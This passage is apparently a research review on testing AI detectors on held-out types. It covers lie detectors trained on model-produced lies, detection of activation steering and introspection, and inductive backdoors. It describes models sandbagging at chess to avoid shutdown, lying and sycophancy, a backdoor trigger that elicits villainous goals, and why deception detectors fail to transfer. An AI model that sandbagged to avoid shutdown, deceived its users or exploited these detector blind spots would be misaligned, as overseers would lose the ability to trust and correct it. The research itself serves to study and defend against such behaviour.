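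Across all of Fomin's datasets, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 when they had trained on other prompts from every dataset, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

### Lie detectors tested on new types of lie

Lie detection is a demanding case because people want a detector to recognise kinds of lie that nobody has collected yet. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026. They trained language models to say whether the models had just lied, using some types of lie for training and others for testing.

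Earlier detectors had done poorly on new types, and one suspected reason was that researchers had trained them on lies that someone else had written. Hopkins and colleagues instead collected lies that the models produced themselves. They set up 12 settings designed to put a model's habits in conflict, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The main kinds of lie were:

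- **Factual lies:** the model contradicts something it said when asked neutrally, for instance to protect a client's reputation.
- **Sandbagging:** the model denies an ability or deliberately does badly, for instance by choosing a poor chess move after a warning that a high rating will get it shut down.
- **Unfaithful explanations:** the model picks an answer because it has a star next to it, then gives a reason that doesn't mention the star.
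- **Sycophancy:** the model switches to the user's mistaken opinion.
- **Roleplay:** the model makes false statements while playing a character, such as a drug company's spokesperson.

#### How the researchers labelled lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so the researchers needed evidence of what each model believed. They asked the model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction between the answers as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed each possible lie alongside the correct answer and other background information, and removed borderline cases.

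This last step changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, where the original method had counted any switch towards the user's opinion as a lie. An unsure model may switch at random, and about half of those switches will agree with the user by chance.

The revised labels are still uncertain, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find even their best labels difficult to trust. They chose GPT-5 because it agreed best overall with a human annotator, but they compared at most ten examples of each kind. Agreement ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy.

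#### What the detectors learned

The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family on about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. Each example was a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model had to answer A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half.

On new examples of the trained types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. The 0.60 is the starting point for the trained types only, so it can't be used to calculate the gain on the held-out types. Before training, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the question. Hopkins and colleagues report that on new types, the trained detectors barely beat the same models without training.

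Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Training on one type of lie didn't help with other types, and neither did combining more datasets to vary the training data. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without any training when the researchers just asked it.

Detectors transferred better between types that looked similar. Those trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on others. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art helped detectors recognise deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay, and detectors trained on other types hardly ever recognised sandbagging.

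The published examples contain cues that could produce this pattern. In the example of an unfaithful explanation, only the lying version has a star on one of the options. In the chess example, only the lying version contains a threat. A detector could learn to respond to the star in one setting and the threat in another, and neither cue would help it in a third. Hopkins and colleagues didn't test for these cues, but they conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of each setting.

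More varied training data sometimes helps. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The most varied training mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Part of the gain may have come from practising the same kind of task, since some of the tests were classification tasks from held-out datasets and the added training data included other classification tasks. But the models also improved at finding information that another model had been trained to keep secret.

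#### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for why the detectors didn't transfer. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When a model follows the star and then explains its choice, the process that writes the explanation may use only the question and have no information about the star's effect. If so, training can't teach the model to report the cause.

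As evidence, they note that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about their own lying. A reader of the transcript doesn't need access to the cause. But they also suggest that the same difference would appear if a model playing a role avoided breaking character when asked about its own honesty, as it may do. They did not look inside the models to find out which explanation was right.

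The second explanation is that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes deception that responds to a cue from deception meant to change someone's beliefs. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to change what the owner thinks. Likewise, a model that agrees with whatever opinion it reads may have no plan to mislead. In one form of sycophancy, where the model judges text presented as its own, GPT-5 changed 46% of the original labels. A detector trained on such examples may learn only to recognise agreement.

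The third is that the context may change what the model believes. If a model holds different beliefs while playing a company spokesperson, contradicting its earlier answer isn't a lie. The labels would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to detect a change of context instead of lies.

Testing a detector on types left out of training shows whether it has learned a skill only if all the types share a core feature. If "lie" covers several unrelated behaviours, no single feature identifies them all, so a detector's failure on new types doesn't show that it took a shortcut. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that deception is varied in this way. Their standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The last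 figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing how it did on that dataset.

Faulty labels probably don't explain everything, though. Qwen3-235B's near-perfect scores suggest that its labels reflect something a capable reader can find in the transcript. But those labels also came from a language model reading the transcript, and Qwen's lies may have been easier to spot than Gemma's.

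#### Lies with better evidence of belief

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a similar failure in *Did you lie?*, which had stronger evidence of what the models believed. They trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. Some models, for instance, assumed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

To check that such a model used the belief, the researchers asked it to translate sentences into French, where the correct word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. Across various unfamiliar situations like this, the two versions of the base model used the trained belief 60% and 78% of the time. The researchers also kept only denials where the belief was visible in the model's written reasoning.

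They then tested three detectors trained on a different type of lie, in which a prompt had led the model to lie. One used the model's activations while the model answered. Another used its activations when it replied to "Did you lie?" The third used its yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives the median results.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
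|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.91 | 0.75 | 85% | 52% |
| Activations at "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 85% | 50% |

The first detector still ranked many of the trained lies above truthful answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold did not suit the new data.

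The trained lies differed from the prompted ones in both their subject and how the model had come to tell them. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a prompt to produce the same lies for the models' hidden beliefs about gender. The "Did you lie?" detector did well on these prompted lies, with a balanced accuracy of 85%, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop in accuracy on the trained ones. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted lies, so the new subject was enough to make them fail.

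*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which introduced the unrelated-questions method, reported that a detector trained only on lies from GPT-3.5 also worked on new topics, other models and other ways of producing lies. The method's success on these held-out types didn't predict success on a later set.

Cooney and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 Pro judge the transcripts, including the models' reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies. This figure probably overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had selected lies where the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

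### Choosing what to hold out: the steering-detection study

A test's held-out examples can look varied to people but all be the same type to the model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, studied whether models can detect *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations. To make a vector for "London", they took the model's activations for "Tell me about London" and subtracted its average activations for 152 everyday words such as "table".

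The researchers used vectors for 500 concepts to fine-tune seven models to detect an added vector and name the concept it represented. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including abstract ideas, chess notation and words in 13 languages. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest model detected 43.3%. None of the models reported a vector when there wasn't one.

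These results show that the models had learned more than a list of 500 concepts. But every vector was made the same way, so the new concepts were new examples of a known type. The researchers also tested vectors made by other methods, all scaled to the same length. The table compares the vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

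| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
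| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection closely followed a vector's cosine similarity to the training vectors, and almost disappeared for vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models had learned to detect particular directions. Whether even the successful detection counts as introspection is a separate dispute.

The models were trained to give the answer in the last row, so it isn't a failure. One in eight of the training examples on detecting vectors contained a random vector of the usual length, and the correct response was that there was no injected thought. For the three rows above the last, the researchers need to decide what the task is before they can count the answers as errors. If the task is to notice any change to the activations, the models should have detected those vectors, but if it is to notice an added concept, a vector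 that carries little of the concept might reasonably get the same answer as random noise.

Holding out only concepts would have given a detection rate of up to 95.5%, while holding out the last three methods would have given a rate of less than 10%, and both figures would have been accurate. Categories that people found natural, such as languages and abstract ideas, made little difference to detection, but a change in direction made a large difference. Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

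### When a model infers the rule behind its triggers

Training on a set of triggers can also teach a model the rule that connects them. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to act like different US presidents in response to strings of digits. Two digits in a fixed position gave the president's number, and the rest were random. In 57201609, for example, the 16 stands for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. They left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could identify them from their strings.

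The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, which set the random choices in each run. In some runs, accuracy on the held-out presidents jumped from chance, which was 83% on this test, to 100% during the second pass through the data. In other runs, it stayed near chance. Performance on the training data improved smoothly in both groups, even when the models in the successful runs learned the rule.

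A researcher who looked only at the trained triggers couldn't have told the two groups apart, and a researcher who trained only one model could have reached either conclusion. Someone who didn't know how high the chance level was might also see 83% as partial success.

The rule may have been relatively easy to infer because GPT-4.1 probably already knew the order of the presidents and only had to connect it to the digits, whereas the lie detectors had no such list to use. The perfect scores also cover only strings with the number in its usual position, so they don't show whether the successful models would recognise it elsewhere.

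Models can also extend what they learn to unseen triggers in unwanted ways. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character from the later films. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the year of the first film, the model sometimes adopted the character's villainous goals from that film, although neither that trigger nor that behaviour was in the training data. Tests that used only the trained triggers would not have revealed this.

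### A procedure for choosing types and reading the gap

These studies suggest the following procedure for a held-out test:

1. **Define the core feature and check the labels.** Have people label a sample of each type without seeing the original labels. If they often disagree about a type, leave it out or report it separately.
2. **Group similar types.** Compare the model's activations for different types, and check which types transfer to each other in a small trial. Hold out whole groups, so that a close relative of the test type doesn't remain in the training data. Include some groups that differ in form as well as subject.
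3. **Keep the type from revealing the label.** Use the same share of positive and negative items in every type, and make the two versions of an item as similar as possible. If a threat appears only with lies, for example, add truthful answers given under the same threat.
4. **Hold out each group in turn, and repeat the training with several seeds.** Set one more group aside until all other decisions are final, because a type that has helped to choose the training settings is no longer unseen.
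5. **Measure the model before and after training,** using new examples of the trained types and examples of the held-out types. Then train another copy on the held-out type itself, to find out how well a model can do on it.

The choice of held-out group can matter more than the choice of detector. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran the same kind of test as Fomin on 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in ordinary tests on new examples. An average over a few held-out types is therefore a rough estimate, and it can hide a type on which the detector fails completely.

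Types may also differ in how common the positive items are. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies the same design to recognising facial movements, gives an example of a movement with a prevalence of 59% in one dataset and 1% in another. A detector that always answered "no" would be right 41% of the time on the first and 99% on the second, but its AUROC would be 0.5 on both. Raw accuracy therefore can't be compared between the two datasets.

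The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the scores on trained and held-out types, but this also depends on how hard the types are. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved on a held-out type:

transfer = (after − before) / (best − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the model's scores on the held-out type before and after training on the other types, and "best" is the score of the copy trained on that type. For example, if the AUROC goes from 0.65 to 0.71 and the copy reaches 0.95, transfer is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. The measure is unreliable when "best" is close to "before", because that leaves little room for improvement.

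The copy's score also helps to explain a failure. Natarajan and colleagues trained such probes on their deception datasets, and nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. So the activations contained the information, and the other probes scored low because they failed to transfer. But the copy may also rely on cues, so its high score doesn't show that the labels are right.

| Result on the held-out type | Likely interpretation |
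|---|---|
| Low before and after, copy also low | The type is too hard or its labels are faulty, so the test says little about transfer |
| Low before and after, copy high | The model learned cues specific to the trained types, or the types have no core feature in common |
| High before and after | The model could already do the task, and training added little |
| Large improvement, copy high | The model learned the skill, or a cue that the trained and held-out types share |
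| AUROC high, balanced accuracy near chance | The ranking transferred but the threshold did not |

The fourth result is the most likely to mislead. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset makes a detector look better than it is if all the datasets were built by similar methods. For example, if every lie in a collection is longer than the truthful answers, a detector that measures length will pass on every held-out type. A crossed test within the held-out types, with long truthful answers and short lies, would show that the detector relies on length.

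## A disputed case: introspection or the detection of anything unusual

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report vectors added to their activations. Some models report such vectors without this training, and researchers disagree about what these models are detecting. The models may be *introspecting*, which means reporting on their own internal states, or they may be responding to anything unusual, whether in their activations or in the prompt. Both explanations fit the original experiment, so later studies changed its design to tell them apart.

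### The injected-thought experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models using *concept injection*. Lindsey made vectors for concepts such as "bread" in the same way as Fonseca Rivera and Africa. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the activations while the model read and answered this question.

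A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector also makes the model talk about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one answer after an injection of "amphitheaters", for example, the model first denied any injected thought, then mentioned amphitheaters for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injection.

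At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When nothing was injected, the standard Claude models reported a thought in 0 of 100 trials, so the true rate could be up to about 3%, still far below 20%. The models often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made their answers incoherent.

Lindsey concludes that these models have a limited and unreliable form of introspective awareness. Lindsey's definition requires a model's description of its state to be accurate, to depend causally on that state, and not to rely on reading its own output. The model must also register the state in some way before describing it, instead of just putting an impulse into words. Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence that the models meet this last requirement. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection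 with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", so some further step seems necessary.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as a response to anything unusual. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that the word was intentional. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. Changing the activations made the model less likely to report a problem, which suggests that it compared the word with the content of its earlier activations. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

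### An explanation that fits the same trials

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first, *privileged access*, requires the model's report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for. The second, *second-order computation*, requires the report to come from a representation about another internal state, such as a representation that an answer was a guess.

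Using internal states isn't enough to meet the second condition, because every layer of a network works on the activations of earlier layers. Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate and would depend on the internal state, but it wouldn't need to represent that state as its own.

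Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But Lindsey used only normal and injected trials, so "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Unusualness could therefore be a cue for injection, just as position was a cue for shape in the star-and-moon pictures. Separating the two requires a crossed test that includes trials on which something is unusual but nobody has changed the activations.

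Lindsey had also suggested that the model might have a mechanism for detecting anomalies. The dispute is therefore partly about what such a mechanism responds to and partly about whether it counts as introspection.

### Pushing the concept through the prompt

Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They left the activations unchanged and preceded the question with text that pushed the model towards a concept, such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Think about sushi constantly". In the first version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected.

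Of the five open models tested, Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. The other four often reported one when only the prompt had changed. These four included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which came closest to reproducing the Claude results. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each of three models reported an injection.

| Model | Normal trials | Injected trials | Prompt-only trials |
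|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. But neither of the two answers it could give identified the prompt as the cause. A page of text written to make a model think about sushi does, in a loose sense, put a thought into it, so "injected" was arguably the better answer.

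The second version removed this problem by adding a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. None of the models could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Llama 3.1 70B was close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues also tried another wording, with these results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt" |
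|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

They count this as a failure because the model attributed real injections to the two causes about equally often. But the model may have had some ability to tell the causes apart. If it had noticed only that something was unusual and then guessed the cause, it should have guessed "injection" equally often after both manipulations. Instead, when it reported a manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a changed prompt.

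This is weak evidence that the model could tell them apart. The results for injected trials varied widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also reported the layer and strength that gave the most correct answers, and this choice favours settings where the vector happens to push the model towards answering "injection".

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on a test with only normal and injected trials isn't evidence of introspection. They don't claim that the models can't introspect, and their results don't show this. A model could represent its own state but not whether the prompt or an injection caused it. A model could also pass the three-option test by detecting some signature of injections, without any second-order computation. The researchers couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations.

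### When the input gives away the internal state

Singh and colleagues also question experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. One experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), uses sentences that describe actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. The researchers train a probe to recognise wrongdoing from a model's activations, then use the probe's score to sort the sentences into two groups. The model sees some sentences with their group labels and has to label new ones. Success might mean that the model can read its own activations, but it could also succeed by judging whether each action is wrong.

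To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe. The new scores still measured something in the activations but no longer matched an obvious property of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label. Another possible explanation for this drop is that a model may have access to meaningful internal states but not to an arbitrary combination of activations.

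Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels from the main directions in which the activations varied. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the input at layer 0, before the network has combined information from different words. The probe did at least as well as the models.

They did the same with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model predicts, on a three-level scale, how strongly it holds each of two conflicting beliefs, such as that France's capital is Paris and that it is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the right level 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one. A probe given only the layer-0 representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

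Like the hypothesis-only classifiers in language inference, these probes show that the test contains usable cues, but not that the models used them. Singh and colleagues also accept that a better version of these experiments could require privileged access. None of this applies to concept injection, where the input contains no information about whether one occurred.

### A general tendency to say yes

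An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". The injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much an injection raised the model's score for "Yes" compared with "No", both when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked something unrelated, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was indistinguishable from zero. This model's "yes" answers are therefore no evidence that it detects injections.

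Hahami and colleagues then asked a question that a bias towards "yes" couldn't help the model answer. They injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked which one. At the best layer and strength, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the correct sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With ten sentences, its accuracy averaged over many layers and strengths was only 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. A model can therefore have usable information about an injection that its yes-or-no answers don't show, but only under some conditions.

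This may help to explain a set of negative results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been altered. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer, but it expressed less confidence after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state, which changed a model's behaviour and could be decoded from its activations. The model almost never reported the state more often than in matched control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

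Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test to meet several of these objections. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to answer immediately with a label or "none", which prevented it from using its own text as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the other trials. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so they overstate the models' performance on concepts in general.

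Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors brought accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the results. Accuracy was also low when the researchers put the concept words in the text instead of injecting the concept vectors. This second control is less useful for this dispute, because an extra word in a list isn't unusual.

Zou and colleagues reject the choice between introspection and anomaly detection. They argue that detecting an internal change is introspection by Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. To check the second condition, they looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. They found that a group of 32 heads had the most influence on whether the model reported a position, while one or two later heads had the most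 influence on which position it reported. A report therefore involves more than one step. But a detector of unusual activity can also have more than one step, so this finding wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials with coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the normal trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

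They also found a form of yes-bias that ordinary control questions miss. Injections had little effect on Qwen's answers to plain factual questions, but Qwen answered yes to some strange questions when the prompt resembled the original one. At one of the settings where it detected injections well, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

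At the best layers, the models still reported injections into themselves more often than they answered yes to any of these questions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is real. Their results also show that control questions need to resemble the original question. Lindsey's controls for Claude were unrelated questions, so they do not rule out this narrower bias.

The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could tell what had been injected, even roughly, their mistakes should have been related to it. Three further experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes:

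- When the researchers made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, while detection rose by up to 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often at later layers.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

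Lindsey counts an answer as a success only if it names the right concept. Since the vector itself makes the model talk about that concept, a correct name is poor evidence that the model knew what it had detected. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the detection introspective. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

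The first of the three experiments also counts against Singh and colleagues' objection that the models respond to anything unusual. When the only manipulation was an unexpected "Bread" in place of "Ok", neither model reported an injection. But one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a page about an obsession, and Singh and colleagues used different models. Giving the obsessive prompts to Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B would be a fairer comparison.

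### Where in training the ability appears

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, examines when models acquire the ability to detect injected thoughts and how that ability works. After pretraining alone, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. It learned to tell the difference during post-training.

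To find the stage responsible, the researchers tested public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved at different points in its training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model was 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a thought on injected trials than on normal ones. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it was 9.8 points more likely to do so.

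The researchers then repeated this stage with variations. Standard DPO gave a difference of 14.4 points. Fine-tuning on only the better answers gave −13.5, so training on good answers wasn't enough. When they shuffled which answer counted as better, the difference almost disappeared. The data didn't need to include any particular subject, and training on any one subject worked to some extent.

Macar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the fully trained Gemma model. They found "gate" features that make the model answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many earlier features, which vary by concept and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal levels during injected trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The pattern in the main gate was much weaker in the pretrained model, which suggests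 that post-training developed the mechanism instead of just teaching the model to report what it could already detect.

This mechanism is hard to reconcile with a simple bias towards "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from one concept to the other and its opposite both caused reports. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations that favours "yes", at most one of the two vectors should cause a report.

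The circuit is easier to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' explanation. Macar and colleagues themselves describe it as detecting anomalies, and nothing about the gates implies that the model represents its own state. They also found that removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training therefore seems to make detection possible while teaching the model to deny having thoughts.

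### Results that would favour each explanation

The explanations make different predictions about four kinds of test:

| Test | Bias towards "yes" | Detector of anything unusual | Detector of changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an unrelated question during an injection | More "yes" answers | No change | No change |
| Asking which of several sentences received the injection | Chance | Above chance | Above chance |
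| Using an unusual prompt without an injection | No report of an injection | Reports an injection | No report of an injection |
| Injecting a concept that already fits the text | Reports an injection | No report of an injection | Reports an injection |

The first two tests rule out a bias towards "yes" as the full explanation, at least for some models. The third has given mixed results, since Singh and colleagues' prompts caused false reports but Lederman and Mahowald's single words caused none. An experimenter could run the fourth by injecting "bread" while the model reads a bread recipe. If the model still reported the injection, it would be responding to more than a mismatch with the text.

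Passing all four tests would not establish that a model performs second-order computation. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to several kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in an answer. They consider such a signal strong but not conclusive evidence, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

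The gate features allow a more direct test of the narrower question. If an obsessive prompt suppresses the same gates that an injection does, the circuit responds to unusual states whatever their cause. If the gates stay active and the model still reports an injection, something other than this circuit produces the false reports, and the circuit may respond only to changes in the activations.

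## When a cue switches on a skill the model already has

A model that does well with a cue and badly without it may lack the skill and rely on the cue, as Hans did when he responded to movements of the questioner's head instead of doing arithmetic. Or it may have the skill but use it only when the cue is there.

A cue that replaces a skill has to convey the answer to each problem. The questioner's head, for example, had to move at a different moment for each sum. A cue that only switches on a skill can be the same for every problem.

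### Two fixed tokens at the start of an answer

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found such a cue in *base models*, language models that have not been post-trained. They mainly tested Ai2's Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They wrote the first two tokens of every answer themselves and let the model continue, without changing its parameters. One token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the other was the word "Okay".

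These two tokens raised accuracy from 42% to 78%. The same model scored 75% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The larger Qwen3-14B went from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright,".

In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the question is how many students the school has. When the answer began with a new line and "Answer", Olmo immediately gave 1002. When it began with the "Okay" cue, Olmo worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got the correct answer, 1251.

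The researchers chose the opening on mathematics problems and then used it unchanged on other tests:

| Test | Base model | Base model with cue | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
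| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

On the two AIME tests, the cue produced only about 50% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These shares are rough because each test has just 30 problems, but they suggest the training did more than make a good opening likely. Wang and colleagues note that longer training pipelines may teach abilities that no opening can bring out.

#### Why the cue cannot contain the solutions

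The opening is the same for all 500 problems, so it contains no information about which answer goes with which problem. The researchers also couldn't have hidden the answers in their choice of opening, because they picked it from only 20 candidates. That choice conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is enough to settle four yes-or-no questions, whereas the cue raised the score by about 180 problems.

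The selection didn't use any correct answers either. The researchers took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write and used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. They then chose the opening whose answers to the same problem agreed most often. When they later tested 500 openings on MATH-500, the best one scored only 1.1 percentage points higher than the one they had chosen.

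Whatever solved the problems was therefore already in the model. It could have been a general method, remembered solutions to similar problems, or both, and the argument doesn't show which.

#### The opening and what follows it

The probability that a model writes a particular answer to a problem is the product of two factors:

p(opening and continuation | problem) = p(opening | problem) × p(continuation | problem, opening)

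A model's overall accuracy is therefore the average of its accuracy after each opening, weighted by how often it writes that opening. Without a cue, 29% of Olmo's answers began with a full stop and a blank line, and 71.6% of these were right. Another 56% began with a full stop and a single new line, and only 24.8% of these were right. The remaining 15% were right 45.6% of the time. The weighted average is 41.5%, which was Olmo's overall accuracy in that sample.

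Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by changing either factor. In the researchers' own training runs, it mostly changed the first, raising the probability that the model opened with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the models from before and after reinforcement learning made similar predictions when given the same text.

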